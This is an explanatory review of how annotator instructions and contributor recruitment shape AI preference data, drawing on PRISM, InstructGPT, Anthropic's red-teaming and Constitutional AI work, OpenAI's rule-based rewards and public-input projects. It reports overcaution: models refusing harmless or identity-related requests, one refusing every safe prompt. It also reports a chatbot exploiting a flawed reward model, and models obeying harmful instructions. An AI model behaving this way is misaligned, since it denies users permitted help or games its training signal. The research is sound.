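A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, out of politeness or to avoid seeming ignorant. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey noticeably changes the results, which suggests that some people would otherwise have picked an answer just to give one.

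A *constructed preference* is an opinion a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. It is sincere, but a different wording could have produced a different opinion. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% death rate.

The third problem is that people may understand the criterion differently. One annotator might take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. They may disagree about which answer is more helpful while agreeing about what each answer offers. Asking them again would not reveal this, because each could apply their own definition consistently. A developer who mistook their disagreement for a difference in values might build a separate model for each group when a clearer instruction would have been enough.

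The most direct evidence that people's answers are unstable comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries chatted with language models and scored the replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

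The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one case of constructed preference, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations. They assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they counted every unstable score for a greeting as a non-attitude. But people in PRISM scored replies from several models side by side, and a plain greeting might deserve a low score next to a friendlier one. The 44 cases also can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers picked out only inconsistent cases.

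They also used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. In 71% of cases, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

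### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points. If that were right, nearly a fifth of the safety judgments in such a dataset would depend on people whose answers may mean little.

Both figures need correcting. The 13.2 points are the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves are equal in size and rated the same prompts, removing one would move the overall average by only half that, or 6.6 points.

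To find the reversals, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the consistent half of the annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The researchers do not explain how these counts produce 18.6%. If the percentage adds the two counts together, removing the inconsistent annotators changed the verdict for about 11% of prompts. Removing half of the annotators at random would probably also change some verdicts, because five votes on a divisive prompt can easily go either way, but the researchers did not run that comparison.

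A bigger problem is how they measured inconsistency. They sorted the prompts into topics such as privacy or self-harm, measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a topic, and divided that by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's ratings. Nobody rated the same prompt twice for this measure. For example, five prompts about weapons might range from a history question to a request for bomb-making instructions. An annotator who rates them all between 90 and 100 will seem consistent, while one who rates them 5, 20, 50, 90 and 100 will seem inconsistent. The second annotator may be making finer distinctions, and might give the same five ratings a month later.

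This could also explain why the annotators who seemed consistent gave higher harm ratings. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude from it that unstable judgments are biased towards permissiveness. But people who consider nearly everything in a sensitive topic harmful will give ratings close to 100, where ratings have little room to vary. A developer who removed the inconsistent annotators would then be removing people with more lenient views. This filtering would make the model stricter even if both groups had answered with equal care.

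The researchers' own analysis suggests that inconsistency depends more on the topic than on the annotator. Differences between topics accounted for about half of the random variation in the inconsistency scores, and differences between annotators for about a ninth. High inconsistency may therefore indicate a varied or difficult topic, in which case the remedy would be to collect more judgments on it or clarify the instructions. Annotators' politics, age, education and other recorded traits hardly predicted their scores, so the filter would probably not exclude any one demographic group, but it could still exclude a point of view held by some people in every group. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

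### Why unstable choices can still be useful

The standard reply to the worry about instability uses *random-utility* models, which are common in economics and treat each choice as the sum of a steady preference and a random element that changes from one occasion to the next. The Bradley–Terry model belongs to this family. On this view, someone who chooses answer A on 75% of occasions has a weak preference for A, and a reward model that sees enough of these choices can recover its strength. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they object that the model treats people with no preference at all, and people whose choices follow the wording, in the same way.

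These two cases are very different. Suppose that half of the annotators have a settled view, and 80% of them prefer A to B. The other half have no view and choose at random, so 65% of all annotators choose A. Under the first section's assumptions, with β = 0.1 and an original model that gave both answers equally often, the trained model would still give A 99.8% of the time, so the random answers make almost no difference.

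Now suppose the question contains a loaded word that hints at B, and nine out of ten people without a view choose B because of it. Support for A falls to 45%, and the trained model gives A only 12% of the time, although nobody with a settled view has changed their mind. People without a view can therefore decide the outcome when the wording is loaded, though they do little harm when it is neutral.

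Two of the matched pairs in PluriHarms show a similar contrast. One pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app, first as a "security researcher" would and then for someone "studying penetration testing". About 22% of people changed their ratings by more than 30 points, but they did so in both directions, so the changes mostly cancelled out and the averages differed by only 1 point. A similar share changed their ratings by that much for the reactor pair, but the wording moved people in the same direction, and the averages were 80 and 65. A developer can detect such a shift in the average only by testing more than one wording.

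Ghafouri and colleagues recommend some inexpensive checks. A developer can show annotators 5% to 8% of the items a second time, after at least 20 other items. On a labelling job that costs $5,000, repeating 5% of the items would add about $250. The developer can also let annotators say they are unsure. To detect the influence of wording, the developer can write two equivalent versions of some questions and give each version to different people.

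It is hard to write equivalent versions of a question that contains a loaded criterion. The researchers give "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?" as an example of a valid pair. But a request for a cruel joke about a classmate's weight could be harmful without being dangerous, so an annotator who rated it differently under the two wordings might still have a stable opinion.

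## Company records: what labellers were told "helpful" and "harmless" meant

Experiments can change one wording at a time, but most use small tasks that researchers invented. AI companies' papers about their own training are less controlled, but they concern real chatbots. Some record what the company asked for, what annotators supplied and how the model then behaved. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. OpenAI used a similar framework for its own annotators, but the two companies gave these words different meanings in their instructions.

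### Helpfulness first

Ouyang and colleagues describe the instructions behind InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training the first section explained. OpenAI chose its labellers with a screening test. Applicants had to identify sensitive prompts and answers, meaning those that could provoke strong negative feelings by being, for example, toxic, sexual, judgmental or political. They also had to rank answers, and OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its researchers on both tasks. Applicants then wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which needed care and an average score of about 6 out of 7, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI made the final choice subjectively.

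The test made it harder for people who disagreed with the researchers about offensive speech to get the job, so the labellers' preferences would have leaned towards the researchers' own even before they read the instructions. As a partial check, OpenAI also hired a group from the same suppliers without screening them. This second group preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, about as often as the screened labellers did. Screening apparently made little difference on ordinary tasks. But only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model involved sensitive content, and about 1% asked for a moral judgment. The two groups could have disagreed sharply about those prompts without much effect on the average.

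While collecting training data, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers "really care about". The researchers say they did not put harmlessness first in training because they would have had to teach the model when to refuse, and they worried that it might then refuse innocent requests. They left that problem to later work.

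The evaluation guideline defined each word and gave examples. A helpful answer followed the user's intention in clear language, without rambling. A harmless one caused no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment or important institutions. Labellers could prefer a much more helpful answer to one that was only slightly more truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Using this test was a choice of values, because it favours the manners of customer service.

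InstructGPT behaved as one might expect of a model trained to put the user first. It usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but when asked to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. With neither request, it was about as toxic as GPT-3. However, the instruction to labellers may not have caused this behaviour. OpenAI did not train a version with harmlessness first for comparison, and any model that gets better at following instructions will probably get better at following harmful ones.

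OpenAI also dropped one loaded criterion during the project. At first, labellers judged whether an answer was "potentially harmful". This required too much guessing about how somebody might use the answer, since a toxic sentence could hurt a customer or help an engineer train a toxicity filter. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. These are closer to the factual questions that Balagopalan and colleagues tested. The change may have affected how often and how consistently labellers objected, but the paper doesn't compare the two sets of labels.

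Even a clear instruction has little effect if annotators rarely get to apply it. The evaluation guideline said that if a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the mistake rather than call the matter unclear. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer and listed several theories. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises for the model to learn how to handle them.

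### Two opposite questions

A month after OpenAI's paper, Anthropic described a different approach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers wanted to test a training method rather than prescribe values. They also thought human feedback was most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to express but hard to write down as rules. And they hoped a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one.

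Röttger and colleagues call this open kind of guideline descriptive, and it led to the disagreement they would expect. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons, when guessing would have produced 50%. About 20 people had supplied some 80% of the data when the researchers first reviewed it. Anthropic decided which workers to keep mainly by the sophistication and variety of their writing, not by how they judged answers, on the theory that people who wrote interesting conversations would also judge well.

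Anthropic gave workers detailed guidance on "helpful". It told them that lying isn't helpful and that the assistant should be polite, should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour, and should refuse highly inappropriate requests. Worked examples showed why an invented air fare was a terrible answer and why advice on introducing a dog to a cat was a good one. Workers got much less guidance on "harmful". Their task was titled "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", and they had to provoke the model into being obnoxious, offensive or harmful, a practice called red teaming. Partway through, a message to the regular workers suggested that they could also count confident factual errors as harmful, so the same label could cover a racial slur or a wrong date, depending on the worker.

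In both the helpfulness and red-teaming tasks, the worker wrote a message, saw two replies and chose one, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the *more helpful* reply, so their conversations tended to improve, while red-teamers chose the *more harmful* reply, so theirs tended to get worse. For training, the reply that a red-teamer had passed over counted as the better one.

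Suppose a red-teamer asks how to shoplift. One reply suggests a method and the other says "I don't know". The worker picks the method as the more harmful reply, so the data records "I don't know" as the better one. The conversation then continues from the shoplifting advice, and the next two replies may both be bad. The data may never include a reply that explains why stealing is wrong or asks whether the person needs money. Bai and colleagues write that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like. They had hoped the models would act more like a hostage negotiator, who keeps talking and tries to change the other person's mind.

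Reward models trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance on harmlessness data, and vice versa. Early chatbots trained on both gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. The researchers thought harmlessness was easier to learn, because a model only has to recognise a risky request and say "I can't answer that". When asked "How do we get rid of homeless people?", a later version still said it didn't understand and asked for clarification.

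In early versions, Anthropic had tried the obvious remedy of asking red-teamers to choose the *less* harmful reply. Workers found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour while choosing the best behaviour, and they made mistakes. Anthropic partly solved the original problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

The two datasets probably differed in more than the question. Anthropic gave its regular workers priority tasks, while a larger and less closely supervised group mostly did red teaming. It also warned red-teamers about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. Anyone who disliked offensive material could easily switch, so the people who stayed may have been selected for a higher tolerance of it.

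### Penalising evasive answers

Eight months later, many of the same researchers concluded in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) that crowdworkers had taught the model to be evasive by rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests. They added that asking workers to choose the more harmful reply may have contributed. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless but useless, and the researchers also wanted the model to explain why it refused a request.

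Anthropic therefore changed the instruction for the people who compared finished models. Earlier raters had chosen the more harmless reply. The new raters were told to prefer the more thoughtful and open reply when two were about equally harmless. Anthropic converted these choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. A 100-point lead means that raters prefer the higher-scoring model in 64% of comparisons.

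The change greatly narrowed the harmlessness gap between models trained only on the helpfulness data and models trained on both datasets. In the earlier paper, the models trained on both had been far ahead. Now their harmlessness scores even fell in the later stages of training. The researchers suspect that these models were becoming more evasive rather than more dangerous, and that labellers gave them lower scores for this under the new instruction.

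Anthropic had also replaced its raters, moving from Mechanical Turk and the freelance site Upwork to a company called Surge AI, and had improved the underlying models. Either change could have narrowed the gap, but a second measurement in the paper supports the researchers' explanation. They scored the same kinds of model for harmfulness from 0 to 4, using a program trained to predict how successful red-teamers would consider their attacks. On this scale, the model trained on both datasets became less harmful as training continued, although its score from the raters fell. A difference in what the two measures counted as harmless explains well why one improved while the other worsened during the same training run, which new raters or better base models can't easily explain.

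This model's training data came from the earlier period, so the new instruction changed the model's score without changing what it had learned. Anyone who compared the two papers' harmlessness scores without reading the instructions would conclude that safety training had become less effective.

To make its models less evasive, Anthropic had an AI system use short written principles to choose between replies. The resulting models were almost never evasive, but with too much training they became harsh towards users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation. This seemed to help, though they judged it by reading examples and did not measure it.

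### Detailed instructions with a gap

OpenAI later wanted almost the opposite kind of refusal. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal reply to a request for help with a crime as a short apology and a statement that the model can't comply, with no criticism of the user. OpenAI's raters in 2024 gave such a reply 7 out of 7, whereas Anthropic's raters in 2022 would have marked it down as evasive. Both companies might call the reply harmless, but they disagree about whether an assistant should explain its objections, and the words "helpful" and "harmless" don't settle that.

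Mu and colleagues argue that vague instructions to annotators can make a model overcautious or judgmental. In one experiment, some annotators favoured replies to messages about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help a user in another country. The paper doesn't report how many annotators did this.

A larger failure occurred despite detailed instructions. The annotators, who had worked on similar prompts for several months, collected four replies to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7, following guidelines on what deserved each score. Some prompts called for a refusal, while others only sounded dangerous, such as a request to classify hateful text, and called for a proper answer. The first model trained on these ratings refused every safe prompt in the test, which also gave it a perfect safety score.

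The researchers traced the problem to an omission in their instructions. They had told annotators to collect varied replies but had not said how many of the safe prompts should include a refusal, which the annotator would then rate as bad. Only about a third of those prompts included one. As a result, the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, so a reward model that rated every refusal as good, whatever the request, would have been right about three quarters of them. The actual reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, and the chatbot learned to exploit this.

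These ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. But the other 99% contained no requests for unsafe content, so nearly everything the reward model learned about refusing came from this 1%.

To correct the data, the researchers replaced one flawed reply to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. A model trained on the corrected data no longer refused everything. This is closer to an experiment than most company records, because the annotators' work stayed the same apart from the replacements. The result shows that the mix of examples mattered, but not that better instructions would have produced the right mix, since the researchers fixed the data themselves.

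Mu and colleagues then compared this second model with two others. Researchers on the team judged replies to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written them.

| Source of safety training | Replies with no disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human ratings, after the correction | 100% | 84.7% |
| An AI grader applying detailed rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

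Even after the correction, the model trained on human ratings refused about 15% of safe requests. The AI grader judged whether simple statements about a reply were true, such as that it contained an apology or judgmental language, and added its score directly during the last stage of training. The model trained with this grader may have struck a better balance because of the precise rules, the grader, or skipping the reward model, since all three differed. OpenAI also wrote the rules and supplied the judges, so the comparison measures how well each method carried out the company's policy. A rater who thought refusals should include an explanation might have ranked the models differently.

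### An audit of the Anthropic data

Anthropic released its helpfulness and harmlessness data to the public. By late 2024, more than 1,000 papers had cited the work and developers had used the data to train over 200 models. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read a random sample of 4,200 of the 42,000 red-team conversations whose replies counted as better, and sorted them into three groups.

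- In 11.8%, the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
- In 44.5%, it avoided harm only by failing, for example by repeating the question, producing nonsense or saying that it didn't understand.
- In 43.7%, it said something harmful, and counted as better only because the alternative was worse.

A developer who assumed that the "better" replies were good would be wrong about most of them. This follows fairly directly from asking workers to choose the more harmful reply and then continuing the conversation from it. The exact shares are less certain, because the researchers did the sorting themselves, with one person reading each conversation, and another reader might count some instances of "I don't know how to do that" as proper refusals.

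They also found that red-teamers interpreted "harmful" very differently. Some asked about violent crime, while others asked about farts or what a person might spell with alphabet soup. All of these count equally in the data. Many workers tried to provoke racism, so words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-team conversations than in the helpful ones. The words "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpful conversations.

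To see what a model would learn from this, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models that had no extensive safety training. They trained one version of each on the helpfulness data alone, a second on all the data, and a third on all the data except conversations whose prompts contained any of 50 words for identity groups.

| Base model | Safe prompts refused: helpfulness data | Safe prompts refused: all data | Safe prompts refused: identity words removed | Unsafe prompts refused: all data | Unsafe prompts refused: identity words removed |
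|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 34% | 23% | 61% | 49% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16% | 17% | 44% | 39% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26% | 21% | 63% | 59% |

The red-team data taught all three models to refuse unsafe requests, as Anthropic intended, but also to refuse many safe ones. When the researchers put different groups into the same harmless questions, the GPT-2 model trained on all the data refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. The models learned from the topics workers chose. Anthropic's instruction had left that choice to the workers and had not asked them to treat any group as a dangerous topic.

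The third version of each model tested whether the identity words caused the needless refusals, with mixed results. Removing those conversations lowered needless refusals in two of the three models, but it also made all three less likely to refuse unsafe prompts, so part of the drop could come from having less safety data of any kind. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would also count some replies from a model that was merely confused. Bai and colleagues had found that larger reward models coped better with the mixture of helpful and harmless data, so the figures for these small models probably overstate what would happen in a commercial chatbot.

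Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cited the dataset. About half described a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which making a model safer makes it less helpful. The audit suggests that some of this trade-off comes from the data. The two goals conflict when a user asks how to kill someone, but not when a model refuses a harmless question because the question mentions Hispanic people.

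### Guidelines since 2025

Companies now warn against some of these faults in public documents. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised several times since 2024, and the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 describe how a model should behave, and both warn against needless refusals and moralising as well as against causing harm. Such documents let the public compare a model's behaviour with the company's stated aims. But they are not labelling guidelines, and a contractor comparing two replies may be working from a different and much shorter text.

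*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked guides for the hundreds of contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. According to one guide, an excellent response understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is written in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and criticise several replies. A reviewer could use the summaries to tell whether two contractors disagreed about a reply or had understood the request differently.

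Contractors have to decide for themselves how much warmth "appropriately" allows, much as Anthropic's workers had to decide what counted as "harmful". The leaked documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. These aims limit warmth somewhat, but a friendly reply to a sad user could still seem kind to one contractor and ingratiating to another. Cox quotes only a little of the guides, so outsiders can't tell whether the guides settle such cases with examples.

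### How much companies disclose

Even the most informative company papers omit important instructions. Ouyang and colleagues reproduced long passages of the guideline for final evaluation, which put harmlessness before helpfulness, but only summarised the one for training data, which put helpfulness first. Anthropic printed excerpts of its 2022 instructions and the full list of principles for its AI judge, but only summarised the rule against evasive replies. Mu and colleagues published code, data and a sample policy, but warned that the sample policy does not reflect any real one.

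Academic papers also often omit details about labelling. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) examined papers that used human labels to train classifiers on Twitter posts, checking whether each reported who the labellers were and what instructions, definitions or examples they received. Reporting varied widely, but for some of these questions "no information" was among the most common findings, and many papers did not say who had done the labelling. The study predates modern chatbots and covers a single field. Together with Rädsch and colleagues' findings on medical imaging, it suggests that such details often went unreported before commercial secrecy gave companies a further reason to withhold them.

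Even full disclosure would not isolate the effect of a wording, because companies change several things at once. OpenAI amended its instructions throughout the InstructGPT project, whenever they proved confusing or its aims became clearer. In the last phase of its 2022 project, Anthropic replaced the chatbot about once a week, and the group of workers talking to it changed over the project. Early and late data from the same company can therefore differ in the instructions, the workers and the replies they judged. None of these papers reports a randomised comparison of old and new instructions.

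Annotators also may not follow the guideline they are given. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers, and 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks they had not been adequately trained for. More than half of those with a target time for each task felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. Workers with complaints may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, so the true figures could be lower. Even so, Flanagan and colleagues' results on time pressure suggest that hurried workers will follow a written guideline less closely.

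## Contributor surveys: who answered open calls for AI training data

A few projects have published their requests for data, the data itself and some facts about the people who supplied it, all of which companies usually keep private. Contributors differed greatly between projects, but so did recruitment, so it is hard to say how much the wording mattered. One of the projects, PRISM, gave the same people three differently worded requests.

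### OpenAssistant's volunteers

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers built a free equivalent of the data behind commercial chatbots. The volunteers wrote questions, answered them as if they were the assistant, and ranked one another's answers. The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, and people wrote about 95% of the messages.

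The project asked volunteers to help "democratize research" on training chatbots to follow human preferences, which at the time only a few laboratories had the data to do. Its community began among English-speaking developers of open-source AI, so many of the people who heard the appeal were presumably already interested in the technology. Spanish became the other main language because prominent figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning publicised the project. Their publicity affected who heard the appeal, which the first section's formula treats separately from the wording.

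The guidelines were long and mostly prescriptive, which in Röttger and colleagues' terms means that they told annotators which standard to apply. They put factual accuracy and helpfulness "first and foremost", and told volunteers to mark down answers without adequate warnings and not to rank answers by their personal beliefs. If a user asked for an opinion, the assistant had to give at least two common viewpoints without presenting any as its own. Volunteers had much more freedom in choosing questions, though they were told to ask about real-life needs and avoid requests that the assistant could only refuse. Their own interests therefore probably affected the topics more than they affected the content of the answers.

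The project posted a survey on its Discord server to find out who its volunteers were. About 2% of the volunteers, 270 people, replied. Of these, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. About 40% had never contributed to an open-source project, so the appeal reached some newcomers. More than 95% were glad they had taken part, but people who disliked the work had probably left before the survey.

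Kilcher and colleagues warn that active contributors were more likely to see the survey and answer it. The survey is therefore a poor guide to the 13,500 volunteers as a whole, but perhaps a better guide to the data, because a small number of "power users" wrote a large share of it. Most volunteers' habits and interests therefore had little influence on the dataset. The website encouraged heavy use by awarding points for each task and publishing daily, weekly and monthly leaderboards.

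The volunteers also did much of the filtering. A reply earned extra points if other users ranked it highly and could lose points if they voted it down, so volunteers had a reason to write what the community liked. If several users marked a message as spam, the system removed it. A toxicity detector gave deleted messages higher average scores than retained ones in all six categories, but the averages were low for both groups, so many deletions must have had other causes, such as factual errors or bad grammar.

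None of this shows that the wording of the appeal attracted young men. Few women contribute to open-source software, and a neutral advertisement in the same chat rooms might have attracted much the same group.

### PRISM's three requests

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. They had to be fluent in English, and the researchers tried to recruit only people who still lived in the country of their birth. The researchers set a quota for each country so that those with the most Prolific workers wouldn't dominate, and they balanced men and women where they could. In the United States and Britain, they used samples that roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

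After completing a survey about themselves, 1,396 of the participants talked with chatbots. They chose one of three kinds of conversation, typed an opening message, and scored up to four replies from different models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They then continued the conversation with the model they had scored highest.

| Type | What participants had to talk about | Topics linked to it |
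|---|---|---|
| Unguided | "anything" | Popular culture, recipes, travel |
| Values | "something important to you or that represents your values" | Relationships, job search, religion |
| Controversy | Something controversial, or on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree | Gender and LGBTQ+ identity, the Israel–Palestine conflict, abortion |

The researchers used software to sort the opening messages into 22 topics, leaving out about 30% that fitted none. Every topic except climate change was significantly linked to the type of conversation. The researchers collected the data in late 2023, soon after the war in Gaza began, and the same request a year earlier would surely have produced fewer questions about Israel.

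The type of conversation also affected which chatbots people liked. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in the controversy conversations but not in the unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. One possible reason is that people gave lower scores to replies that refused to answer and, to a lesser extent, to those with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". This would lower a cautious model's scores more on abortion than on recipes. But these features, together with length and formatting, explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Kirk and colleagues also suspect that some participants gave an offensive model a high score because it would be more fun to talk to.

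If such ratings became training data, a developer who asked for controversial conversations would reward somewhat different behaviour from one who let people talk about anything, even if the raters were the same people with the same opinions.

### How well PRISM controlled the comparison

PRISM rules out a selection effect better than the other projects do. Its consent form was titled "Your Feedback on AI Language Models" and told people only that they could write about various topics. Participants saw the words "values" and "controversial" after they had joined, and nearly all of them answered all three requests. The differences in topic are therefore mostly response effects, although some of the 104 people who completed only the survey may have been put off by the next stage.

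The researchers asked each participant for two conversations of each type but did not set the order. Participants picked the type before each conversation. The screen showed how many conversations they had completed in total but not how many of each type, and some lost count. To compare the models, the researchers used only the 1,246 participants who had completed at least one conversation of each type, and kept equal numbers of each type.

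Free choice makes the results harder to interpret. Someone who already wanted to ask about abortion could have filed the question under "controversy", so the strong link between request and topic may come partly from people sorting questions they would have asked anyway. Participants may also have left the controversial conversations until last, when they were tired or had learned what the models would refuse to discuss. The ratings differ partly because the topics do, so they don't show how the word "controversial" would change a person's rating of the same reply. To measure the effect of the wording properly, the researchers would have had to give each participant one request at random.

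### Rules from the public

PRISM collected reactions to particular replies. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, instead asked the public for general rules. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they turned the answers into a constitution, a list of written principles for training a chatbot.

A survey company supplied 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because the company's system didn't allow it. They also excluded people unfamiliar with "generative AI" by asking whether candidates had read news about it or discussed it with family or friends. An earlier trial without this screening had produced poor data. They assumed the exclusion would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of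 or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But that figure suggests the screening could have excluded a large minority of adults, and people who follow AI news may well want different things from a chatbot.

The instructions told participants that their rules would help train an AI chatbot and that its makers wanted it to behave in line with the public's values. Participants voted "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on other people's statements. They could add their own after voting on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer.

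The researchers supplied 21 example statements at the start, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. They tried to cover a range of views, such as putting the needs of marginalised communities first and protecting free speech even when the content might be harmful. They doubt that the examples affected the result, because only the earliest participants were especially likely to see them. But those participants wrote the statements that later ones read. In trials without examples, people were confused and often proposed rules outside the project's scope, so the examples clearly influenced what people wrote. Parmar and colleagues found that workers copy sample questions, so the examples probably influenced the topics too.

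### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, irrelevant or unintelligible statements, and anything "hateful or offensive". Removing duplicates wouldn't change the range of views much, but deciding what is "hateful or offensive" requires a value judgment, which the researchers applied to the public's opinions about how a chatbot should behave. They also removed some rules that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". That was technically sensible, but it meant the final rules omitted something that some of the public evidently wanted. Where they could, the researchers rewrote a statement instead of deleting it.

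They then chose the statements with the broadest support. From the pattern of votes, software divided the participants into two groups, A and B, and gave each statement a score:

score = share of A who agree × share of B who agree

Suppose group A contains two thirds of the participants. A statement supported by 95% of group A and 60% of group B has 83% support overall but scores only 0.57. A statement supported by 86% of each group scores 0.74. The lowest score among the included statements was about 0.72, so only the second statement would be included. Fewer than half of the 275 statements scored high enough.

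*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly true because either of the two large groups could block a statement. A minority too small or too scattered to form its own group could not block one. If 5% of each group objected to a rule that everyone else supported, the rule would still score 0.90. The method also favours rules that hardly anyone disputes, so the resulting constitution is a poor guide to what the public thinks about divisive questions.

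When Anthropic announced the project in October 2023, it reported that the public's constitution and its own had about half of their ideas in common. The public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and they more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic's version drew on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Some of the difference therefore probably comes from how people wrote the two lists, as well as from what each group valued. The researchers had also set the public's list at 95 distinct ideas to match Anthropic's, so the lengths can't be compared. (A later section covers the chatbot trained on the public's rules.)

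### OpenAI's and Meta's exercises

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged example answers, because the company's Model Spec is too long to put to a vote. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. All of them had to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each, and gave their reasons. OpenAI had generated three answers to represent different realistic opinions and used its model GPT-4o to generate the fourth. A separate AI system then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time, but less often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

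The 80% figure may overstate the public's support for the document. The AI system had already learned from human preference data, so it could have agreed with participants for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. The average also depends on how many prompts touched on the disputed subjects. OpenAI chose the prompts, so participants' interests did not determine the topics as they did in PRISM.

OpenAI also decided which suggestions to adopt. Staff and AI systems turned the participants' rankings and reasons into proposed changes, and internal reviewers accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Their reasons included risks that participants had no chance to consider, such as the use of a permissive rule for mass political manipulation. This may have been wise, but it still filtered the participants' views. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected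 what they meant. Earlier that year, OpenAI had mentioned pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* has since listed collective alignment among the kinds of public feedback the company is investing in.

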